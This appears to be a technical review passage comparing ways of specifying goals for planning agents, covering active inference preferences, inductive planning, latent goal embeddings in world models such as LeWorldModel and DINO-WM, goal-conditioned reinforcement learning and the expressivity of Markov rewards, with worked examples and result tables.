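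In a simple version of Pong, an agent learned from 1,024 frames selected from 21,280 frames of random play. Each selected sequence began with a rewarded outcome, ended with a hit and contained no misses. The agent compressed these frames into 233 events in about 18 seconds. It treated events that included a hit as intended states and worked backwards from them. From nearly every event, it found a route to a hit within 16 events, or 64 time steps.

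The reward selected the training data and identified the events to aim for, but it was not used to calculate the value of an action. This approach combines a reward signal with a goal in latent state space, and the designer does not have to interpret the learned states. However, any fault in the reward signal would carry over to the intended states, because the agent would aim for whatever events the signal had marked.

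In the run that Friston and colleagues report, the agent played Pong for 512 frames without missing, even though they made its actions partly random. They also trained it on 2,048 selected frames and tested it on a simplified version of Breakout, in which the player knocks out rows of targets with a ball. The agent sometimes missed in Breakout, then resumed play once it recognised an event that could lead to a hit.

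These results do not show how much the backward search contributed. The agent's model contained only sequences that ended in success, so it would tend to predict competent play even without an intended state. Friston and colleagues explain that the search helps the agent choose the shortest of several successful routes, but they did not run the agent without the search. They also chose not to compare the performance of their methods with that of others, although they consider it self-evident that their methods generally learn from fewer examples.

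### Schemas that supply a new goal

An intended state can also come from a higher level of the agent's model. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, simulated a task that other researchers had given to rodents. An animal collects rewards at four locations in a maze in the order A, B, C, D and then A again. The order stays the same across blocks of trials, but the locations change.

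The upper level of the simulated agent learns the order of the goals, which Van de Maele and colleagues call a schema. The lower level has a map of 105 locations and plans routes between them. A learned table of counts connects the two levels by recording where the agent expects to find each goal in the current block. When the agent finds a reward, it strongly increases the count for that location. When it finds nothing, it slightly increases the counts for all the other locations.

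The agent draws a location at random according to these counts and makes it the intended state. It keeps that destination until it arrives or finds a reward, so the planner always has an exact goal, even while the agent is unsure where the reward is. A designer therefore doesn't have to state the goal in advance, although the reward signal still determines which guesses the agent retains.

Van de Maele and colleagues also gave each state a penalty that grows with its distance from the intended one, instead of penalizing every ineligible state equally. A short detour then incurs a smaller penalty than a long one. For the robot in room 2, moving left ends two rooms further from the dock than moving right, so the penalty would have to exceed about 1.04 per room to outweigh the lamp.

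The agents faced 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. One agent learned its schema from 50,000 random steps in the first block and then performed close to optimally on the other 39, learning only the new locations in each. An agent that learned the schema during the task also came close. An agent without a schema, trained on 20 of the blocks, generalised poorly to the rest. Training on all 40 raised its average performance to the level of the schema-based agents, but the agent still failed to settle on a solution in three blocks.

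The comparison is good evidence for reusing a schema, but it does not test inductive planning, because every agent had the same lower level and used the same method to reach its chosen location. Performance also depended on whether the upper level's latent states could represent the task. In a variant where the second and fourth goals were in the same place, agents with one latent state for that location often could not tell where to go next. With two, performance was close to the maximum, because the agent could tell whether it had arrived from A or C.

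Van de Maele and colleagues also propose a biological counterpart to the penalty. Some neurons in the frontal cortex of rodents respond to how far the animal has progressed towards its next goal, whatever that goal is. The expected penalty at the agent's location changes in a similar way along a route. Van de Maele and colleagues describe the match as qualitative, and in their simulation progress amounts to distance from the goal.

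### Checking the software

Most inductive planning experiments depend on a large body of MATLAB code that leaves many details implicit. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) translated the routines behind renormalising models into Python and compared the two versions step by step. Their demonstrations included a Pong-like game in which the agent extends its model with reference to goal states. The Python version reproduced the MATLAB results on all the routines they checked, usually to within one part in ten million.

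This makes the models easier for other groups to inspect, but a faithful translation also reproduces any weaknesses in the original. Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston and Da Costa, say that their tests do not independently validate the framework, and they leave comparisons with other methods for later. Their planning equations use expected free energy without the penalty H, so their account clarifies more about the models used in inductive planning than about the planning itself.

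The fast learning procedure creates a latent state for each pattern it finds in the training sequence, and the agent does not automatically add new ones when it later encounters something unfamiliar. A designer can therefore mark as intended only a condition that resembles something in the training data. If the robot's training had never included the dock, its model would have no latent state for the designer to mark.

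## Goal embeddings in learned world models

In inductive planning, the designer marks one state in a list of latent states as the goal. A neural network that learns its own latent space has no such list, because its latent state is a vector, often of hundreds of numbers. The designer can instead give the agent a picture of the desired outcome. The network converts the picture into a vector called the goal embedding, and the agent looks for actions that bring its latent state close to that vector.

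In this method, the designer specifies an observation, as with preferred observations, but the agent measures its progress in latent space, as with intended states. The agent needs neither a reward function nor a reward reading from a sensor.

### Searching for a plan

The agent has two networks. An encoder turns an image o into a latent state z. A predictor takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, define the cost of a sequence of H actions as

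C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where z_g = enc(o_g).

The cost is the squared distance between ẑ_H, the predicted latent state after the last action, and z_g, the embedding of the goal image o_g.

A robot's joint can usually turn by any amount, so the agent can't list every possible sequence. It uses the cross-entropy method, which improves a set of random guesses. With LeWorldModel's standard settings, the steps are:

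1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Use the predictor to find the final latent state for each sequence.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Change the mean and spread of the distribution to match those 30, and draw 300 new sequences from it.
5. After 30 rounds, carry out some or all of the resulting plan, take a new image and plan again.

Tschantz and colleagues used the same kind of search, but their agent scored plans by predicted reward and information gain. The objective here has no information term, so the agent never acts just to find something out. The search also takes a lot of computation. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) counts 9,000 simulated sequences and 45,000 predictor calls for each plan.

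Suppose the robot in the row of rooms has a camera, and its encoder converts each image into two numbers, one for position along the row and one for brightness. The designer supplies a picture of the dock.

| Room | Embedding | Squared distance from the goal embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lamp) | (0, 4) | 16 |
| 2 (start) | (1, 0) | 25 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 20 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 17 |
| 5 (dock) | (4, 4) | 0 |

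If the robot plans three moves ahead, it finds a route to the dock with a cost of zero. If it plans only two moves ahead, the lowest cost it can reach is 16, in the lamp's room, so it goes left, which is the wrong direction. It then stays there, because every other room within two moves has a higher cost. A reward-maximising robot with the same short horizon would have no reason to prefer going left.

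### The trouble with matching pixels

*Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) explains why comparing predicted images directly with the goal image, without an embedding, works poorly. If the goal is behind a door, the view in front of the door looks nothing like the goal image, although the agent only has to open the door. Two very different situations can also produce nearly identical images.

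They demonstrated this second problem with Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm has to put its tip inside a sphere. The arm occupies few pixels, and the background never changes. On a scale where the goal image scored 1.00, an image of the arm in a very different pose scored 0.98. An active inference agent that matched pixels failed in every run.

Their alternative learns a score for how well an image and a latent state fit together:

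f(o, s) = h(o) · g(s),

where h and g are neural networks that each produce a vector, and the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Training raises the score for an image and the latent state it came from, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The agent then learns a policy that leads to latent states with a high score for the goal image.

This contrastive agent learned both the easy and hard versions of Reacher. It also succeeded when videos played in the background, even though its goal image had the original plain background. Dreamer, which learned from reward, failed this test because its model used its capacity to reconstruct the videos.

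In a grid task where the goal was a green square in one corner, the learned score was high in all four corners. It rose most steeply around the green corner, and the agent usually found the goal. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt see the high scores as evidence that the model had learned something about the meaning of the images. The score's limitation was that it was also high for corners that resembled the goal without being close to it. The researchers warn that an agent that has never seen the goal may settle for the most similar state it knows.

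### From LeCun's proposal to LeWorldModel

Much of the later work follows the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to predict the embedding of a future observation instead of the observation itself, so the embedding can leave out unimportant details that are hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

During training, the encoder can learn to give every image the same embedding. The predictor is then always right, but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the difference between the systems is in how they prevent it.

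Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, avoided collapse by keeping an existing encoder, DINOv2, unchanged. DINOv2 had already been trained on a large collection of images, so only the predictor had to learn from recordings of the robot's environment. Zhou and colleagues tested the system on six kinds of task, including mazes, pushing a block, arranging a rope and gathering loose particles into a square. Each task had a randomly chosen goal image, and the system had no rewards or expert demonstrations. They report that success on the hardest tasks improved by an average of 45% over earlier world models.

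V-JEPA 2, from 2025, applied joint-embedding prediction at a larger scale. It was first trained on a large amount of video, then adapted to predict the effects of actions and plan for robots (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, *SAGE*, 2026).

LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from images. The training objective combines the error in predicting the next embedding with a penalty when the embeddings do not follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The penalty prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, because identical embeddings have no spread. It is computed by projecting the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and testing the distribution along each one. The model has about 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues needed only one GPU and a few hours to train it. Its planning speed is up to 48 times that of DINO-WM,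 because it represents each image with one vector of 192 numbers instead of a vector for each patch.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) changes the predictor. LeWorldModel predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up. The new version predicts the result of the first action, the first two actions and so on, each directly from the current latent state. This cut the time needed for a plan from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. The paper compares success rates on four tasks: moving through a doorway (Two-Room), positioning an arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). PLDM, the first system in the table, is an earlier JEPA that also learns its own encoder.

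| System | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |

These rates are less impressive than they look because researchers typically test such systems with goals about 25 time steps away, roughly the length of one plan. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports that an arm that did nothing would succeed in 56% of Cube trials at that distance. Small differences between systems also mean little, because results vary between tests. Nguyen, Xu and Huang measured LeWorldModel's success at 82.5% on Push-T and 70.3% on Reacher, averaged over three runs of 200 trials.

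### Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives its goal as an extra input, which can be an image. The value function Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g), where g is the goal, and the reward is 1 when the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn from recordings without reward labels, because any state that a recording reaches can serve as the goal for the steps before it.

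After training, a goal-conditioned policy chooses an action with a single calculation, whereas a latent planner has to search for one. But the planner does not need to have been trained to reach similar goals, as long as its predictor is accurate along the way.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared the two approaches directly. They used PLDM as the latent planner and five model-free methods:

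- GCBC imitates the actions that led to a given goal in the recordings.
- GCIQL learns a goal-conditioned value function, and uses it to train a policy.
- HIQL learns one policy that chooses subgoals and another that reaches them.
- CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states by contrasting matched and mismatched pairs.
- HILP learns a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction through that space.

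PLDM planned with a sampling method other than the cross-entropy method. It sought to minimise the sum of the distances from the goal at every predicted step, which favours plans that arrive early. Sobal and colleagues created 23 datasets of varying size and quality for two navigation environments.

In the first environment, a dot had to pass through a door to reach a random point in another room within 200 steps. The full dataset contained 3 million steps, and the dot passed through the door in about 35% of the recordings. In a second dataset of the same size, it never did. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

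| Method | Good data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (latent planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

When good data was plentiful, the latent planning method, PLDM, performed worst of the methods compared. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM learns only the environment's dynamics, so it benefits less than the other methods from examples of competent behaviour.

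The second dataset tests whether a method can combine partial routes, which researchers call stitching. Latent planning (PLDM) did better than the four goal-conditioned methods but failed about two times in three, while HILP never failed. HILP and PLDM again did best when the recordings were too short to cover a whole route and when they came from random movement. The goal-conditioned methods did poorly in these cases because the recordings rarely included both a start and a distant goal.

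Latent planning had a clear advantage with very little data, reaching almost 50% success after a few thousand steps of experience, fewer than any other method needed. HILP needed more data than most methods.

Planning had its largest advantage in the second environment, a set of mazes on a 4 × 4 grid. When Sobal and colleagues trained and tested on the same maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. They then trained on between 5 and 40 mazes and tested on new ones. PLDM generalised best, even after training on only five, and it was the only method that kept working as the test mazes became less like the training ones. Planning only requires predicting what happens when the agent moves towards a wall, whereas a goal-conditioned policy has to output the right direction.

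Planning also made it easy to change the task. To make the dot run away from a pursuer, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that the planner maximised the dot's distance from the pursuer. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, which they adapted by reversing its direction of movement. The other methods could not attempt the task because they only accept a state to reach as a goal.

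These benefits came with much slower episodes. In the two-room environment, an episode took PLDM 13.44 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. Sobal and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over from simple navigation to physical robots. HILP achieved a perfect score on stitching without planning, which suggests that an agent benefits greatly from a latent space whose distances match the number of steps between states. PLDM's training did not directly aim for such a space.

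### When latent distance misleads

Sommer and Schilling prove that even a world model that predicts perfectly may not have useful distances in its latent space. If two goals lie in different directions from the agent's latent state, one can always stretch the latent space to make either goal nearer than the other, and adjust the encoder and predictor so that every prediction remains correct.

If the robot's encoder halves the brightness number and the predictor changes to match, the model predicts exactly as well as before. But the squared distances to the goal from rooms 1 to 5 become 16, 13, 8, 5 and 0, so the robot now heads for the dock even if it plans only one move ahead.

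LeWorldModel's training penalty discourages this kind of stretching by favouring an equal spread in every direction, but it does not make distance match the number of steps to the goal. No ordinary distance could match that number exactly when an action cannot be undone, because the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, compared pairs of states and measured how often the one closer to a goal also had the smaller latent distance to it. Both states in a pair were neighbours of a state a given number of moves from the goal, and guessing would score 50%. In a medium-sized maze, LeWorldModel scored 99% one move from the goal but only 59% at six moves, where each move was a block of five time steps. The planner's success rate fell accordingly, from 50% for goals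 50 time steps away to 13% for goals 200 time steps away.

Larger encoders did not solve the problem, as the signal faded as quickly with V-JEPA 2 as with raw pixels. An embedding can fix pixel matching's problem with Reacher, but any method that compares whole images may rate views from opposite sides of a wall as similar.

Sakib and colleagues found a different problem in tasks with objects. In nine Meta-World tasks, moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object in the wrong place. A planner could therefore get a low cost by matching the arm's pose in the goal image and ignoring the object. When they gave the planner the exact simulator instead of a learned predictor, it solved none of 72 episodes, so the failures came from the cost and not from prediction errors.

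### Closer targets and better embeddings

Latent distance works well over short ranges, so one remedy is to give the planner a closer target. Sakib and colleagues build a graph from the frames of the training recordings, linking consecutive frames and frames with very similar embeddings. They search backwards from the goal to find the shortest route through the graph, much as inductive planning does with discrete states. The planner then aims for a frame a few moves ahead on that route. For object-pushing tasks, they penalize jumps between recordings, because two similar frames may show the object in different places with no recorded push to connect them.

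| Task | Distance to goal | LeWorldModel | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 200 steps | 13% | 85% |
| Large maze | 400 steps | 8% | 87% |
| Push-T | 150 steps | 5% | 71% |
| Cube | 150 steps | 19% | 39% |

In the medium maze, changing only the target produced nearly all the improvement, and doubling the planning horizon did not help. The method needs recordings that cover the route, although it still succeeded 63% of the time in that maze with 1% of the recordings. Goal-conditioned policies also had difficulty with distant goals, and the best, GCBC, succeeded 51% of the time in the medium maze and 18% in the large one.

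Cheng and colleagues train a network to produce the nearby targets. Given the current latent state, the goal embedding and the time remaining, it predicts a latent state the agent should reach next. A second network proposes actions for getting there, and LeWorldModel evaluates and refines them. For goals 150 steps away, this method raised the success rate from 4.7% to 64.7% on Push-T and from 20.7% to 67.3% on Cube. However, the subgoal network takes the number of steps to the goal as an input, and that number may be unknown when a robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

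In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) change the embedding instead. In a cube-stacking task, success required the robot's hand to be within 2 cm of its position in the goal image. When they estimated the hand's position from LeWorldModel's latent state, the typical error was 3.2 cm, so the latent state did not encode the position precisely enough to distinguish success from failure.

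One method adds a term to the training objective that penalises errors in estimating the quantities that determine success. Applying this term to the hand's position cut the typical error in estimating it to 0.14 cm but did not significantly change the success rate. Applying it to both the hand and the object raised success from 30.1% to about 35%. The best versions also gained 3.5 percentage points on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube. Each comparison used 2,000 trials but only one training run per model. The gains are modest because the planner still measures distance across the whole embedding, which can give little weight to a quantity even when the embedding records it precisely. The designer also has to know what counts as success before training, so the world model is no longer independent of the task.

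### The return of learned values

Sommer and Schilling replace latent distance with a learned value function, which estimates how many steps it takes to get from a latent state to the goal embedding. They train it on recordings with temporal-difference learning, the technique behind Q-learning. The planner then searches for actions that lead to a state with few steps remaining.

With LeWorldModel in Two-Room, using a learned value function raised the cross-entropy method's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0% on goals 100 steps away. Two points close together on opposite sides of the wall can be many steps apart, and the value function learned to account for this. With PLDM as the world model, however, success on the same task fell slightly, from 52.0% to 49.3%. On Reacher, where LeWorldModel's latent distance was already a good guide, the value function reduced success from 98.7% to 88.0%.

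Sommer and Schilling also trained a network to improve plans, using the value function to measure their quality. This planner, RP1, needed 9 simulated sequences per decision instead of 9,000, and reached 99.3% in Two-Room with LeWorldModel and 94.0% with PLDM. In some failures on the Cube task, RP1 exploited an error in the world model, which predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after the gripper had missed it. Further training on RP1's own attempts made this error much less common.

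Nguyen, Xu and Huang remove the search altogether. They train a small network on LeWorldModel's embeddings to predict the next action from the current latent state, the goal embedding and the number of steps remaining. It learns by imitating recorded actions, without rewards or values, and is in effect a goal-conditioned policy. On four tasks, each tested with 50 and 200 trials per run, it matched or beat the cross-entropy method in seven of the eight comparisons, with less than a hundredth of the computation per decision. On Cube, for example, it succeeded in 98.7% of trials in the larger test, compared with 67.0% for the cross-entropy method. The designer still specifies the goal with a picture, but the agent no longer predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one.

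## When the three specifications produce the same behaviour

Specifications that look different produce the same behaviour when they rank an agent's options in the same order. A simple formula turns a reward function into a preference distribution. When actions have deterministic results, an intended state works like a penalty for every step before the agent reaches it. Both translations can fail when chance affects the outcome, or when the agent should gather information before it acts.

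### From rewards to preferences

The formula that Sajid and colleagues use to turn utilities into preferences over reward readings also works for states. Da Costa and colleagues include a number λ that sets the strength of the preference distribution C(s):

C(s) = exp(λR(s)) ÷ Σ exp(λR(s′)).

Taking logarithms gives −ln C(s) = −λR(s) + a constant. The constant is the same for every state, so among plans of equal length, the plan whose states are most probable under C also has the highest total reward.

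If the robot receives a reward of 1 in room 5 and 0 elsewhere, λ = 3.58 reproduces its earlier preferences, with a probability of 0.9 for room 5 and 0.025 for each other room. At λ = 10, the probability for room 5 rises to 0.9998. A designer can also convert preferences into a reward by using ln C(s), provided that no state has a probability of zero.

The two forms differ in how they respond to scale. In Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward function is a notation whose numbers mean nothing except through the preferences they express. If a designer triples every reward, a reward maximiser behaves exactly as before. But tripling every reward in the formula triples λ, which sharpens the preference distribution and can change what an active inference agent does. When the agent can observe its state, its expected free energy is

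G = −λE[R(s)] − H[Q(s)] + a constant.

H[Q(s)] is the entropy of the states the agent predicts, so λ sets how much reward it will give up for a more varied future. As λ grows without limit, the agent maximises reward and uses entropy only to break ties. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent that breaks ties this way as keeping its options open.

### One step ahead and many steps ahead

Da Costa and colleagues proved that, for an active inference agent with these preferences, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy earns at least as much expected reward as any other fixed sequence. They assume a fixed number of time steps, known transition probabilities, exact beliefs about the state, and the limit in which λ goes to infinity.

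That is weaker than it sounds, because the best fixed sequence of actions may not be the best way to act. An optimal agent chooses the best action in whatever state it reaches, as the Bellman equation requires. The standard form of active inference, which scores fixed sequences, is guaranteed to be optimal only when it plans one step ahead.

Suppose a robot can make two moves. It can walk to a slow charger for a certain reward of 0.6, or take a lift that comes out at random on the left or right of its dock. After taking the lift, it would see which side it was on and could dock with its second move, for a reward of 1. But under any fixed sequence that starts with the lift, the second move is chosen before the robot sees its side, so it docks only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. With a large λ, the standard agent therefore walks. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities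 in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the same reason for the failure beyond one step.

A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, solves this problem. It scores an action by assuming that the agent will respond as well as possible to whatever happens next:

G(a | s) = KL[Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ C(s′)] + E[ minₐ′ G(a′ | s′) ].

The expectation is taken over the possible next states. This agent credits the lift with the full reward of 1 and takes the lift. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the limit of large λ, the recursion coincides with ordinary backward induction, so it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The result extends to partially observed problems if the agent's beliefs are exact. The published sophisticated inference algorithm approximates those beliefs to save computation, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

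When the result of every move is certain and the agent knows where it starts, a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a plan that adapts, because there are no surprises to respond to. Even then, λ has to be large enough, because the standard agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action, and many mediocre plans can outweigh one excellent plan. Suppose one action begins a plan worth 1 and nine plans worth 0, while another begins ten plans worth 0.5. The totals are proportional to e^λ + 9 and 10e^(λ/2), so the agent picks the second action whenever λ is below about 4.4.

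### The cost of planning without expecting to learn

A standard active inference agent plans open-loop, meaning it predicts how its belief will change as it moves but leaves out what it will learn from observations on the way. It still updates its belief when those observations arrive. Wei examined how much reward an agent might lose by planning this way, compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the most reward possible in a partially observed problem. The Bayes-optimal agent's plans take into account that it will receive new observations and update its belief.

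An open-loop planner that maximises only reward assigns no value to looking before it acts. Suppose a robot's dock is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Choosing the correct door earns 1 and choosing the wrong one earns 0, and the robot gets no feedback on its choice. It can also spend one step looking, which always reveals the correct door. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Planner | Value of choosing now | Value of looking first |
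|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Open-loop, reward only | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Open-loop, reward and information gain | 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.693/λ |

The reward-only planner guesses, because it expects to learn nothing by looking. Expected free energy adds the information gain from looking, here ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which counts for less relative to reward as λ rises, so the robot looks first if λ is below about 13.9. Once it has looked, it has nothing more to learn and goes through the correct door.

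In this example the information bonus makes up for the defect in the planning, and Wei's main theorem is a general version of that idea. It puts an upper limit on the regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent:

regret of the reward-only open-loop planner ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (D + 1)γR_max I/(1 − γ)²

regret of the active inference agent ≤ the same limit − (D + 1)I/(1 − γ).

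Here, I is the average information gain per step when the Bayes-optimal agent acts, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The term ε measures how far the open-loop planner's values disagree with the optimal agent's choices. D bounds how much more often either agent reaches a given situation than the optimal agent does.

The improvement is modest over long horizons. With R_max = 1, the information gain lowers the second term of the limit by a ninth at γ = 0.9, but by only about 1% at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case limits on the loss, so reducing them does not prove that the loss itself is lower.

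The assumptions are demanding too. The reward must be strong enough, relative to the information gain, to keep the agent on its task. The theorem also assumes that the active inference agent's values disagree with the optimal choices no more than the reward-only planner's do. Finally, every action the agents take must have an expected information gain of at least 2. The robot's on-off sensor can provide at most 0.693, so the theorem does not cover the robot. Wei calls the assumptions about the agents' behaviour conservative and says that the last one is partly a mathematical convenience.

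The two sets of results conflict on how large λ should be. The proofs by Da Costa and colleagues require λ to go to infinity, but that removes the information bonus an open-loop planner relies on, so with a very large λ the robot at the two doors guesses. A sophisticated agent does not have this problem because it already values an observation for the reward it will lead to. Wei points out that adding the bonus may lead such an agent to collect more information than the task needs, unless λ is high.

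### Matching a distribution or maximising a reward

The specifications can also disagree for reasons other than information. Sajid and colleagues point out that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent that matches a preference distribution tries to visit states in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

Suppose an agent can observe its state, and its preference distribution C assigns probability 0.7 to state X and 0.3 to state Y. One action always leads to X. The other leads to X with probability 0.7 and to Y with probability 0.3. Because the state is observable, the ambiguity term is zero and expected free energy equals the risk, KL[Q(s) ‖ C(s)].

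| Action | Risk | Expected log preference | Risk with λ tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to X for certain | 0.357 | −0.357 | 0.076 |
| Random, 70% X and 30% Y | 0 | −0.611 | 0.227 |

The risk minimiser takes the random action because that action matches its preferences exactly. An agent that receives the log preference as its reward takes the certain action, because any chance of Y, the worse state, lowers its average reward. Tripling λ changes the preferences to about 0.927 and 0.073, and the risk minimiser then takes the certain action as well. It switches when λ reaches about 2.4 times its original value.

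Suppose we replace the random action with one that always leads to Y. The risks are then 0.357 for going to X and 1.204 for going to Y. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest risk goes to X every time, just like the reward maximiser. But an agent that draws its action from the softmax goes to X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3, so it matches its preferences. Whether an agent matches or maximises can therefore depend on how it turns scores into actions.

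The random action's advantage comes from the shape of the objective. Expected reward is a weighted average, so a mixture of two outcomes cannot score higher than the better one. Risk is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the predicted probabilities, so a mixture can have lower risk than either outcome alone. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) uses this kind of structure to bring active inference into reinforcement learning theory. For agents that respond to what happens along the way, it formulates the minimisation of expected free energy as a convex Markov decision process, which generalises the ordinary kind by allowing the objective to be a curved function of how often the agent visits each state.

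### An intended state as a cost per step

Inductive planning has a simple equivalent in reinforcement learning when each move has only one possible result. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, with no discount. If the shortest route from a state takes d moves, the best return from there is −d. An agent that is n moves from the goal therefore does best by moving to a state that is n − 1 moves away.

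Inductive planning leads to the same choice. It penalises every next state from which the agent could not reach the goal in n − 1 moves. One move cannot bring the agent closer than n − 1 moves from the goal, so only next states at exactly that distance avoid the penalty. For the robot in room 2, both rules allow only a move to the right.

This holds only if the agent knows its current state and the penalty K is large enough that expected free energy affects only the choice between equally short routes. A designer could also reproduce that tie-breaking by adding a second, very small penalty to the reward function, but any part of it that depends on information would have to be a function of the agent's belief instead of its state.

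Preferences can produce the same behaviour. If the robot has a preference of 0.9 for a contact sensor reading of 1, which occurs only at the dock, the penalty for each step away from the dock is 2.20 higher than for a step at the dock. With a preference of 0.9 for room 5 itself, the difference is 3.58. Either way, the total penalty depends mainly on how many steps the robot spends elsewhere, so the best plan is the shortest route, if the robot looks at least three moves ahead. The preference for seeing the charging light is the exception, because the robot can satisfy it sooner at the lamp in room 1.

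### A shortcut that breaks the equivalence

The equivalence between an intended state and a cost per step can fail when the result of a move is uncertain. The following example is a calculation from Friston and colleagues' published algorithm, not one of their simulations. An agent can take a safe route that always reaches the goal in two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise traps the agent permanently.

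Suppose the threshold ε is 0.1. The planner then treats the shortcut as a one-step route to the goal and penalises every next state except the goal. The shortcut has an 80% chance of leading to a penalised state, so its penalty is 0.8K. The safe route always leads first to a halfway point, so its penalty is the full K.

If the two actions have the same expected free energy, the agent prefers the shortcut. With K = 6.9, it takes the shortcut with 80% probability, and a larger K raises that probability. An agent that always took the more probable action would end up in the trap four times out of five.

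A reward maximiser that earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step takes the safe route, which is worth 0.98, compared with 0.19 for the shortcut. It would keep taking the safe route until the penalty per step reached 0.8. The reward of −1 per step until arrival also favours the safe route, because an agent in the trap would keep losing 1 per step forever.

In the earlier example, the lift sometimes dropped the robot in room 1, but this only wasted time. Here the mistake is permanent, even though inductive planning is meant to keep an agent out of dead ends. Raising ε above 0.2 would again solve the problem. Giving the trap a strongly dispreferred observation might also work, since the shortcut would then have a higher expected free energy. Both fixes require the designer to anticipate the problem, whereas a planner that keeps the probabilities handles it automatically.

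### Goals that a Markov reward cannot express

Reward functions also have limits. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Most of the work on the hypothesis's limits concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest state and action.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who divides all possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They proved that for some divisions, no reward function makes every acceptable policy optimal and every unacceptable one worse. One example is a grid in which the agent may go up, down, left or right, as long as it always moves in the same direction. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then up and right are both optimal actions in any square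 that both policies visit. A policy that switches between them there must be optimal too, even though it is unacceptable.

This happens because the state records only the agent's position, while the task also depends on its previous direction. If the designer adds that direction to the state, a reward function can penalise turning. An intended state or a preference over positions has the same limitation and can be fixed in the same way.

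Abel and colleagues also found that such tasks are not rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many kinds of small environment, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every kind, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, but it requires knowledge of the environment. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

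In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, instead of between policies. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, even if the verdict is that they are equally good |
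| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

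The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a number for each complete history. The fifth makes it possible to divide that number into rewards for individual steps. If t is a first step and h is the history that follows, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, so the theorem covers more than the usual fixed discount.

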